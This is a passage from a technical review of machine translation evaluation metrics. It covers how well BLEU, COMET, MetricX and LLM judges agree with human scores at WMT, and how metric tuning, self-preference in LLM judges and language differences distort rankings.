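| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
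| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and ESIM is an early trained metric. A single change in the range explains why all five reference-based metrics fell, and why BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1 on the full set. The small difference between BLEU's 0.97 and YiSi-1's 0.99 means that BLEU's errors were nearly twice as large relative to the differences in quality.

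The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the output with the source instead of a reference, fell further than the narrower range explains. It should have fallen to about 0.65, but it fell to about zero. The metric was at fault, because it gave one terrible system a low score but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to the human scores, which the outlier had hidden.

The fit is less close elsewhere. For English to Kazakh, where nine systems remain, the value of u needed to explain the fall in each metric's correlation ranges from 0.24 to 0.52, so noise must also contribute. Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati to English, most metrics scored the worst system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Leaving that system out would hide a serious error, so both correlations are worth publishing.

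### Whether the weakness on bad translations is real

The formula can be applied to the sentences from 2016 as well. Fomicheva and Specia also split them into four equal groups by human score. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the top and bottom quarters each have 49% of the full spread, and the two middle quarters only 19%. A metric that was equally good everywhere would then have these correlations:

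| Metric | Predicted, outer quarters | Bottom quarter | Top quarter, no exact matches | Predicted, middle quarters | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-F-comp | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Meteor | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| chrF | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

In the middle quarters, the metrics did about as well as predicted. Their correlations there are very low, but the narrow range of quality is enough to explain this. Fomicheva and Specia instead took the low correlations to mean that metrics miss fine distinctions. In the top quarter, all the metrics except chrF also matched the prediction.

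In the bottom quarter, all four metrics correlated less with human scores than the narrower range of quality alone would predict, and BLEU and Cobalt-F-comp had almost no correlation. chrF did equally well on the best and worst translations. Most of these metrics are therefore really weaker on bad translations, although noisier human scores must contribute to the drop.

The prediction assumes normally distributed scores and a straight-line relation, and real scores never fit those assumptions exactly. Fomicheva and Specia used a method that needs neither assumption. They fitted a small two-dimensional bell curve around each point on a plot of metric scores against human scores and took its correlation. If one bell curve described all the data, this local correlation would be the same everywhere, so a narrow range of scores cannot produce a trend in it. The local correlation was higher for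 better translations with every metric they plotted, though the trend was weaker for chrF.

They also tested metrics on 2,000 medical translations from German to English, which translators had sorted into four levels by how much correction they needed. For each level, they measured how much each metric's scores overlapped with its scores for the other levels. With every metric, the overlap was greater for the worst level than for the best. For BLEU, it was 0.67 for the worst level and 0.58 for the best. This is weaker evidence because few translations were in the worst level, but it suggests that metrics are less reliable on bad translations, as does the earlier finding that they detect deliberate damage in them less often.

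These metrics are all older than the ones used today, and most of them count overlap with a reference translation. The explanation based on missing matches does not apply to an LLM judge that reads the source. The 2016 evidence therefore shows that a metric can be weak on bad translations, but it does not establish whether current metrics are.

### Comparing near-perfect translations

For several years, WMT's tests provided little evidence of how well metrics tell good translations apart. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, note that even people struggle to rank systems of nearly equal quality. Because each segment had few ratings, the segment-level test left out every pair of translations whose human scores differed by less than about 25 points out of 100. For English to Chinese, this removed 83% of the pairs. The rule kept out noise, but the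 scores of two good translations of the same text would rarely differ enough for the pair to be included.

Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested those close comparisons directly. They counted a translation as high-quality if annotators had found no major error in it, which was true of more than half the translations in each dataset they used. Then they computed Spearman's correlation among translations of the same source text. These are some of the results for English to German in 2023:

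| Metric | Kind | All translations | High-quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET XXL | Trained | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| MetricX-23-QE | Trained, reference-free | 0.470 | 0.292 |
| GEMBA-MQM | LLM judge | 0.462 | 0.368 |
| COMET | Trained | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| xCOMET XL | Trained | 0.461 | 0.250 |
| MaTESe | Trained, marks errors | 0.341 | 0.254 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.303 | 0.146 |

Every metric did worse on the high-quality translations. This was inevitable because those translations' MQM scores all lie between 0 and −5 and many are tied, so the overall drop is not evidence that metrics fail on good translations.

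Across all translations, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, correlated with human scores about as well as COMET and xCOMET XL. On the high-quality translations, it kept most of its correlation, while COMET lost more than half. A narrower range of quality alone would have lowered all three correlations by about the same amount, so the difference must come from the metrics.

Ties probably explain much of it. Agrawal and colleagues note that metrics which mark errors can give two flawless translations the same score, as an MQM annotator would, but COMET almost never does. MaTESe, which also marks errors, fell less than most metrics too. GEMBA-MQM's lead may therefore come more from giving equally good translations the same score than from finding subtle mistakes.

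These metrics are now old, and the LLM judges that led the 2026 campaign are far stronger than GPT-4 was. But their segment-level lead was measured on translations of every quality, and the 2023 results show that metrics with equal correlations on such a mixture can perform very differently on the good translations.

Another way to test this is to introduce errors deliberately. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) compared translations with copies that differed by one error of a kind scholars care about. Neural metrics did much better than overlap metrics, and MetricX-24 did best, though it still missed some errors. Metrics detected omissions and changes of meaning inconsistently. Neither a narrow range nor disagreement between annotators can explain these failures, because the better version is known in advance. Classical Chinese is unusual,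 though, and metrics may do better on languages with more training data.

### Recognizing error-free translations

A publisher may only need to know which translations it can use without a human check, rather than how the good ones rank. To decide this, it has to compare each translation's metric score with a threshold.

A translation with no errors should get the highest possible score. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by putting each metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and counting 0.99 or more as a prediction that the translation was perfect. Nine of the 15 metrics failed to score perfect translations that high. GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4, had the best F1 score, but it often rated GPT-4's own translations as error-free when people had found errors in them.

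The threshold put metrics such as COMET and BLEURT at a disadvantage, because they were trained to predict averaged human ratings and rarely reach the top of their scale. A COMET user would look for the score above which most translations are perfect, which might be 0.90. The result shows that a raw score can't be taken as a direct judgment of whether a translation is perfect, but it doesn't show how well these metrics could separate perfect translations from the rest if the threshold were chosen for each metric.

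WMT (2026) made this separation a task of its own. A segment counts as error-free if an annotator gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. Entrants may not use references, since a publisher wouldn't have any. The main statistic is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and TN are the numbers of segments correctly labelled error-free and faulty, and FP and FN are the numbers wrongly labelled error-free and faulty, then

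MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means that every label is right, and 0 means that the labels are no better than chance. WMT chose MCC because one of the two classes is probably much larger than the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments are error-free. A program that calls every segment faulty is right 80% of the time but gets an MCC of 0. Another program labels 150 segments error-free, 100 of them correctly. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 85%, but its MCC is 0.49.

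Choosing a threshold is also difficult for entrants. Garland and Berger compared two versions of their LLM judge that separated good and bad translations about equally well across all thresholds. One had a slightly higher MCC at its best threshold, but its MCC dropped a lot if the threshold moved a little. They preferred versions whose MCC stayed high over a wide range of thresholds, because they had to set the threshold on data from the older human protocol.

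Disagreement between annotators also limits how well any entrant can score. In the trial of the new protocol, the best system averaged just below the cut-off of 85, and two annotators' scores typically differed by far more than that gap. Many segments must therefore be error-free according to one annotator and faulty according to another. A low MCC could result from a poor metric or from unreliable labels.

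### Recognizing catastrophic translations

At the other extreme, Lavie and colleagues gave metrics the same test as the second annotators, which was to find the WMT25 translations that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric and language pair, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. These are some of the results for translation from English, in percent:

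| | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 86 | 78 | 46 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 39 | 54 | 84 |
| Claude 4 | 73 | 61 | 49 | 77 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 55 | 58 | 41 | 84 |
| YiSi-1 | 47 | 43 | 43 | 79 |
| COMET-22 | 42 | 30 | 44 | 79 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 29 | 25 | 47 | 76 |
| chrF | 17 | 36 | 41 | 80 |
| Source-only sentinel | 8 | 18 | 26 | 76 |

The Arabic results look impressive until one notices that the source-only sentinel, which never sees the translation, reached 76%. No metric scored lower than that, and about half scored exactly 76% or 77%. The likely reason is that a program can get this score by flagging everything. If a share p of the translations is catastrophic, flagging all of them finds every case and is right p of the time, which gives

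F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every Arabic translation as catastrophic would give an F1 score of 76%, which implies that about 61% of them apparently were catastrophic, many because they were in the wrong variety of the language. Even the best metrics scored only slightly higher, at 84%. The second annotator reached 98%, so people could plainly see the problem and the fault lies with the metrics.

Serbian is a better test, because catastrophic translations were rare and flagging everything would score 7% at most. On Serbian, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 came fairly close to the second annotator, while chrF was little better than the sentinel. This may be because some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which shares hardly any characters with a Cyrillic reference. chrF would have given those outputs very low scores, but annotators may not have scored most of them below 10.

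For Icelandic, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did better than the second annotator. Annotators agreed so little on which Icelandic, Russian and Estonian translations were catastrophic that low scores in these languages reflect the annotators' disagreement as much as the metrics' weakness. For Estonian, the second annotator reached only 24% and no metric exceeded 23%.

All these figures are somewhat too high because Lavie and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the human scores. Someone screening new translations would have to choose a threshold in advance.

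Metrics that rank ordinary translations well can be poor at finding terrible ones. The ranking by average F1 over the six language pairs tested was very different from the main one. Claude 4 came first of 45 metrics, although its frequent ties had put it near the bottom at the segment level, because ties between two decent translations do no harm when the aim is to find terrible ones. CometKiwi 22 came fourth, despite ranking near the bottom on whole systems, and chrF fell from joint second in the overall ranking to 31st. The gaps for Serbian are probably too large to be noise, and a narrow range cannot reverse an order.

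Some severe errors can be detected without a quality metric. A language-identification program can detect the wrong alphabet or language, and comparing the lengths of source and output can reveal missing text. WMT lists both checks among the methods it welcomes for the task on error-free segments.

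## Does the ranking depend on which system produced the text?

The ranking of metrics can change depending on which systems are tested. It changed at WMT25 when the organisers left out translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics.

Metrics' accuracy on damaged outputs also varied by system. But that test compared each output only with damaged copies of itself, so it could not show whether a metric scores one system's outputs higher than another's of equal quality. Someone choosing between two systems needs a given score to mean the same quality for both.

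### How a metric can be fair on average and still favour one system

In an invented example, systems A and B each translate ten sentences. A metric gives 0.8 to five of each system's translations and 0.6 to the other five. People score the same translations with MQM, where 0 is perfect:

| Metric score | Human average, A | Human average, B | Human average, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
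| 0.6 | −4 | −8 | −6 |
| All outputs | −3 | −6 | −4.5 |

Systems A and B both average 0.7 on the metric, although people score A three points higher on average. The metric does not reflect this gap, even though higher metric scores go with higher human scores for A, for B and for the pooled data.

Real metrics have the same fault. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, examined xCOMET on WMT's 2023 Chinese-to-English translations. An xCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to a human score of about −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the system people ranked first, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, which they ranked last.

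Their measure of **system dependence** works as follows:

1. Pool the outputs of all systems and fit a curve that converts each metric score into the average human score for outputs with that score. The curve may never fall as the metric score rises.
2. Convert all of one system's metric scores with this curve and average the results.
3. Subtract the system's real human average. The result is its expected deviation (ED), which is positive if the metric overrates the system.
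4. Subtract the lowest ED from the highest. The result is the metric's system dependence (SysDep).

If f is the curve, m the metric's scores for system k and h the human ones, then

ED(k) = average of f(m) − average of h

SysDep = highest ED − lowest ED

In the invented example, the curve converts 0.8 to −3 and 0.6 to −6, so both systems get a converted average of −4.5. The ED is −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so SysDep is 3, which equals the real difference between the two systems.

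The WMT data from 2023 covered three language pairs with 12 to 15 systems each. For Chinese to English, people had rated 1,177 segments per system. These are some of the results for xCOMET:

| System | Human score | Human rank | xCOMET rank | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | 1 | 2 | −0.82 |
| GPT-4 | −2.31 | 2 | 1 | −0.49 |
| Online-A | −3.79 | 6 | 8 | −0.03 |
| Online-M | −5.43 | 12 | 15 | 0.53 |
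| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 | 15 | 12 | 2.00 |

SysDep is 2.82 points, more than half the penalty for a major error. A system's rank depends on the EDs of other systems as well as its own. xCOMET's score for Online-A was almost exactly right, but Online-A still fell two places because xCOMET's scores for the two systems just below it were too high.

### Favouritism or plain inaccuracy

SysDep also rises when a metric is merely inaccurate. A metric that gave every output the same score would favour nobody, but the curve would convert all its scores to the overall human average. Good systems would look underrated and bad ones overrated. SysDep would then equal the gap in human scores between the best and worst systems, which is the first row of this table:

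| | English to German | Hebrew to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst system | 10.50 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| BLEU | 9.02 | 2.06 | 4.23 |
| YiSi-1 | 5.95 | 1.60 | 3.65 |
| COMET | 4.29 | 1.64 | 3.35 |
| xCOMET (ensemble) | 2.83 | 1.53 | 2.82 |
| MetricX-23 | 2.57 | 1.33 | 3.04 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.58 |

BLEU's SysDep is at least 84% of the gap in every language pair. This doesn't mean that BLEU is more biased towards particular systems than COMET is, because BLEU scores for single segments are such poor indicators of quality that the curve is probably almost flat.

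Inaccuracy alone should make the ED rise steadily as systems get worse, so a break in that pattern is better evidence of favouritism. xCOMET's English-to-German results break it. The worst system, AIRC, had a human average of −14.2, and xCOMET overrated it by 0.57. Two versions of NLLB, Meta's translation model, had better human averages (−9.5 and −10.8), but xCOMET overrated them by more (1.14 and 1.79). GEMBA-MQM followed the expected pattern, with EDs of 1.70 for AIRC and −0.14 and 0.44 for the NLLB versions. xCOMET therefore seems to have favoured NLLB's translations.

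To check for chance, von Däniken and colleagues split a single system's outputs into random halves ten times and treated the 20 halves as separate systems. For Chinese to English, SysDep between halves never exceeded 1.14 for any metric, while the lowest value between real systems was 1.58. The result for Hebrew to English was similarly clear. For English to German, with only 460 rated segments per system, the halves of one system sometimes differed as much as real systems did. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the first two language pairs. The check cannot separate favouritism from inaccuracy, because two halves of one system are equally good.

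### How tuning exploits a metric's errors

Every metric overrates some translations, but these errors largely cancel out in an average unless something selects for them. Developers select for them whenever they use the metric to filter training data, reward a model in training or choose among candidate translations.

**Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding** uses a reference-based metric to choose among candidates when no reference exists. It scores each candidate against all the others as if they were references, then outputs the one with the highest average score. A translation that resembles many of the others is less likely to contain an unusual mistake.

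Selecting outputs by a metric inflates their scores on that metric. Suppose a system generates 20 candidate translations per sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. The candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so does the metric's error, which is unrelated to quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the selected candidate will on average score 2.6 points above the mean. Only 1.3 of those points are better quality and the rest are error, so the measured gain is twice the real one.

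Switching to another metric solves the problem only if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the first. If the correlation is 0.5, the new metric will show a gain of 2.0 points, which is still 1.5 times the real gain.

### The WMT25 results without metric-tuned systems

Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level results using only translation systems that were very unlikely to be metric-tuned, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. These are some of the SPA values, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references:

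| Metric | All systems | Reduced set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| hw-tsc | 0.557 | 0.652 | +0.095 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| Command R7B | 0.568 | 0.478 | −0.090 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.374 | −0.091 |

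On the reduced set, BLEU no longer led COMET-22, and chrF's lead shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. Metric-tuned systems could therefore explain most of the older metrics' surprising advantage over COMET-22 that year. They do not explain why GPT-4.1 came first, since it still led COMET-22 by 0.070.

Lavie and colleagues point out that the COMET family showed the clearest gains, as expected, since developers are most likely to tune on these metrics. Overlap metrics hardly changed, probably because few developers optimise for them today.

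The reduced set also has fewer systems and a different mix of them, which alone could change the results. The metric UvA-MT scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. That model also took part as a translation system, so the metric scored its own model's translations. UvA-MT's SPA fell when those translations were left out, though it should have risen if the metric favoured them. The SPA of Command R7B, a small LLM judge, fell by almost as much.

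The sentinel may have risen because it starts from the same language model as COMET-22 and learned from similar WMT ratings, so tuning on COMET may also have inflated its scores for the tuned systems. Or fluency may be a better guide to quality among the remaining systems. The reduced set was not just easier to rank, or BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 would have gained as well. Repeatedly removing the same number of untuned systems at random would show how much of each change comes from tuning, but Lavie and colleagues report no such test.

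### Metric interference in controlled experiments

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports several experiments that change only how the metric is used, which avoids the problem of a different mix of systems. The paper uses the term **metric interference** for what happens when developers evaluate a system with a metric that has already influenced its outputs, or with a related metric. The influence is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect if it shapes the model through training.

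To test indirect interference, one study trained four copies of Gemma 2B, a small language model, each on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One copy got random examples, and each of the others got the examples scored highest by a different metric (CometKiwi, MetricX or xCOMET). For English-to-Chinese translation, each of these metrics gave its best score to the copy trained on its own selection. All three of these copies scored higher than the random one on most metrics, so filtering probably helped, but the scores didn't show which filter was best.

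Direct interference had a stronger effect. Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, translated the same English texts into Chinese in different ways. In greedy decoding, it always picked the most probable next word piece. In MBR decoding, a metric chose among 20 candidates. Lower is better for MetricX:

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 1.40 |
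| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 1.29 |

According to COMET, the translations clearly improved when COMET was used to choose outputs and got slightly worse when BLEURT was used. BLEURT scores lead to the opposite conclusion. The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalizes good paraphrases.

Human scores from WMT's 2024 campaign provide better evidence. A version of Tower-v2 that used MBR decoding with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgement. In English to Chinese translation, Pombal and colleagues compared score differences for this system with those for GPT-4, which had not used COMET. For the same difference in human scores, the difference in COMET scores was more favourable to Tower-v2 than to GPT-4.

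Choosing outputs with an LLM judge can also raise that judge's score while other metrics fall. When Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, chose among Tower-v2's candidate Chinese-to-English translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

### Remedies

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. For a system that did use COMET to choose its translations, it replaces the real score with the predicted one. The other metrics' scores may also be inflated, but usually by less.

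They tested it on the 2024 data by computing SPA over the pairs of systems that included Tower-v2. The strong systems were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Metric | Tower-v2 against all systems | Tower-v2 against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

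MintAdjust was no better than plain COMET over all pairs. Its lead of 0.007 on strong systems comes from at most three pairs per language, too few to establish an advantage. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656 over all pairs, but this figure is probably too high because that version was the best of 18 tested on the same human scores.

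Every alternative metric did worse than COMET itself in this test, and chrF, the one least closely related to COMET, did worst. A metric can evaluate strong systems poorly even if nobody has tuned on it.

Averaging several metrics is another common remedy. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combined three trained metrics with two LLM judges for most language pairs, but the combination still overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT. The WMT25 organisers noted that trained metrics correlate with one another, and that some teams had used the combination's LLM judge, GEMBA-ESA, as a reward model.

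An average can also hide disagreement about a particular system. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the combined ranking put a system named Yolu nearly level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 5.4 and 5.6, where 1 is best. All three trained metrics scored Yolu higher, while GPT-4.1 as a judge gave it 63.9 out of 100 and Gemini 84.5. The ranking doesn't include how Yolu was trained, so tuning to the metrics may not be the reason for the disagreement. But a gap that large between kinds of metric is a good reason to have people rate the translations.

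LLM judges may soon lose the advantage they had in 2025, when systems tuned to metrics hardly affected the strongest judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several candidate translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and outputs the one with the most votes. It therefore exploits the errors of LLM judges, as earlier systems exploited COMET's.

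The safest rule, given by Lavie and colleagues, is not to compare versions of a system with a metric that played any part in training it. Human scores for even a sample of the system's own outputs are better still. Von Däniken and colleagues point to an earlier method that uses these scores to correct the metric's average for that system, without assuming that the metric behaves the same way on other systems.

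### Do LLM judges prefer their own models' outputs?

An LLM judge can favour a system that nobody tuned using the judge, if the two are the same model or come from the same company. For example, GPT-4 tends to label its own faulty translations error-free. This bias is hard to identify because models that judge well usually also write well, so a judge that scores its own outputs highest may be right.

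Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly this can mislead. They had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answer 194 general prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs, for 9,312 judgements in all. No model judged its own answers, only those of a relative. The obvious way to measure preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half:

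| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the same-family judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's support for other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Other judges' support for this family | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Preference, comparing families | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Preference, comparing judges | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, but the obvious measure of bias makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair. Qwen's answers were better than average, which accounts for more than half of its judge's apparent bias. Yi's answers were weak, which hid its judge's bias. Across the four families, the obvious measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

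The corrected preference was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human judgements of the answers did not reduce the preference. But the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the answers they labelled, so small differences in quality could still contribute to it.

Familiarity may explain much of the remaining effect. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language models give higher scores than people do to text the models can easily predict, whoever wrote it. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned each word piece about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, but this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the effect.

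Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested judges on selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, but a judge can still recognize a familiar style in a translation.

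The bias also differs between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own outputs. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared two judges, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the same outputs. The gap between their scores was about 0.12 whether or not a DeepSeek model had written the output, so there was no sign that the DeepSeek judge favored DeepSeek models.

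For translation, judges' bias toward models from their own company appears to be small. *M-GATE* (August 2026), a benchmark, used some of the models it tested, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as judges. Judges gave much higher scores to models from their own company, but mostly because those models translated well. After controls for quality, only the Google judge showed a notable preference.

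The preliminary WMT25 scores allow a similar check, because GPT-4.1 and Command A both produced translations and judged them. For English to Czech, GPT-4.1 scored its own translations 7.2 points out of 100 above Command A's. Command A also scored GPT-4.1's translations higher than its own, by 6.0 points. The two models' combined self-preference therefore accounts for at most 1.2 points of the 7.2-point gap. For Egyptian Arabic, it accounts for at most 1.5 points.

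Self-preference can be stronger when a model also writes the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had models generate source texts, translate them and score the results. Models that also wrote the references tended to produce source texts that suited their own translation strengths. This bias was stronger in low-resource languages, where each model relies on a narrow set of phrases that make its outputs distinctive.

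Some of what researchers call self-preference may be metric interference, which occurs when a metric scores outputs it helped to select. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a translation system for classical texts, one LLM judge helps to choose the output and another reports its quality. The judge that helped choose the outputs scored them 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than the other judge did in all 12 test conditions. Selection alone would produce such a gap, but so would greater leniency in the first judge. Having both judges score translations that neither had helped to choose would separate these explanations.

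Comparing judges can reveal only the biases on which they differ. *M-GATE* acknowledges that if all three of its judges prefer phrasing typical of language models, its method will not detect that preference. Such a shared bias would favour nearly every modern translation system over a human translator, and measuring it requires human scores.

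## Does the ranking hold across languages, domains and references?

The ranking of metrics changes with the language, and probably with the subject matter and the quality of the references. In 2025, chrF agreed with human judgments better than COMET-22 did on translations into African languages, while a COMET metric did better than chrF for Indian languages.

Other differences between languages, such as how closely the raters agree, raise or lower every metric's correlation and don't help in choosing a metric.

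### The same score in two languages

A COMET score of 0.8 can mean a much better translation in one language than in another. Trained metrics like COMET learn their scale from human ratings, and rater strictness and translation quality both vary by language. Many languages have no ratings. Scores from overlap metrics also depend on the writing system. A Chinese sentence has far fewer characters than its German equivalent, so one wrong word breaks up a larger share of the matching character sequences.

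Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and Fudan University built *XQ-MEval* (2026) to measure the effect. They took 102 English sentences with good translations into nine languages and had GPT-4o add major errors to the translations, one at a time. Each error was extra information, an omission, a mistranslation or a phrase left in English. Native speakers rejected the failed attempts, and the researchers then combined up to five errors in one translation. Each error carries a penalty of five MQM points, so a French and a Sinhala translation with three errors each should count as equally bad.

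COMET-22 scored them very differently. These are its average scores out of 100:

| Errors | French | German | Chinese | Japanese | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

A Sinhala translation with five errors got about the same score as a French one with two. Other metrics score Sinhala lower than other languages for the same number of errors. For translations with three errors, xCOMET gave Sinhala 37 and German 74, so the same correction for a language would not work for every metric.

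This matters when a company applies one threshold to all its languages or a developer averages scores over languages, but not when someone compares two systems in one language, because the metric treats both systems the same way. Suppose system A makes one error per sentence in French and four in Sinhala, while system B makes three in French and one in Sinhala. System B makes fewer errors, but COMET-22 would give A an average of 84.7 and B an average of 83.5, because an error lowers the score more in French than in Sinhala.

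*XQ-MEval* summarises these differences with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a metric's scores across languages divided by their mean. By this measure MetricX-23 looks nearly five times as inconsistent as COMET-22. But the result depends on where a scale has its zero. MetricX gives a perfect translation 0, so its averages are small numbers, while COMET's all lie well above 60. A fairer comparison divides the standard deviation by the number of points a metric takes off for one more error. For translations with three errors, this gives:

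| Metric | Coefficient of variation | Points per error | Spread across languages, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 5.0% | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| CometKiwi 22 | 2.7% | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| BLEURT | 7.3% | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| xCOMET | 20.5% | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| COMET-22 | 5.1% | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| MetricX-23 | 23.8% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| chrF++ | 12.0% | 6.6 | 1.3 |

COMET-22 and MetricX-23 are equally inconsistent across languages. For either metric, the choice of language typically shifts the score by as much as one major error would. chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, is the least consistent, mainly because it gives low scores to Chinese and Japanese.

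The proposed remedy is to standardise scores within each language before averaging:

z = (score − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the metric's mean and standard deviation for that language on the artificial translations. The team then ranked ten artificial systems that translated into all nine languages. Standardising raised Kendall's τ with the true order from 0.89 to 0.93 for COMET-22, and from 0.90 to 0.91 for CometKiwi 22, which had less bias to remove. On real translations into German and Spanish, a later CometKiwi improved only from 0.45 to 0.47.

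The artificial errors may also differ more between languages than the team assumed. GPT-4o could have damaged longer stretches of text in some languages, and only one person checked the Sinhala, Lao and Vietnamese sentences. But real German and Russian translations of similar MQM quality also received different scores, particularly from xCOMET, so the artificial errors don't fully explain the bias.

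### African and Indian languages

Whether the order of metrics changes is a separate question, and answering it takes human scores in each language. Li, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions*, had such scores for 11 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. Their challenge set, SSA-MTE, contains 12,768 translations of news sentences from English, French or Portuguese. One person rated how well each translation preserved the meaning. These are some of the correlations, averaged over the languages:

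| Metric | Kind | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-COMET | Trained, with African ratings from SSA-MTE | 0.630 | 0.688 |
| AfriCOMET | Trained, with an African-focused base model | 0.552 | 0.599 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.506 | 0.532 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Trained | 0.490 | 0.550 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.389 | 0.336 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.363 | 0.405 |
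| CometKiwi 22 | Trained, reference-free | 0.244 | 0.253 |
| Translation-only sentinel | Control | 0.102 | 0.107 |

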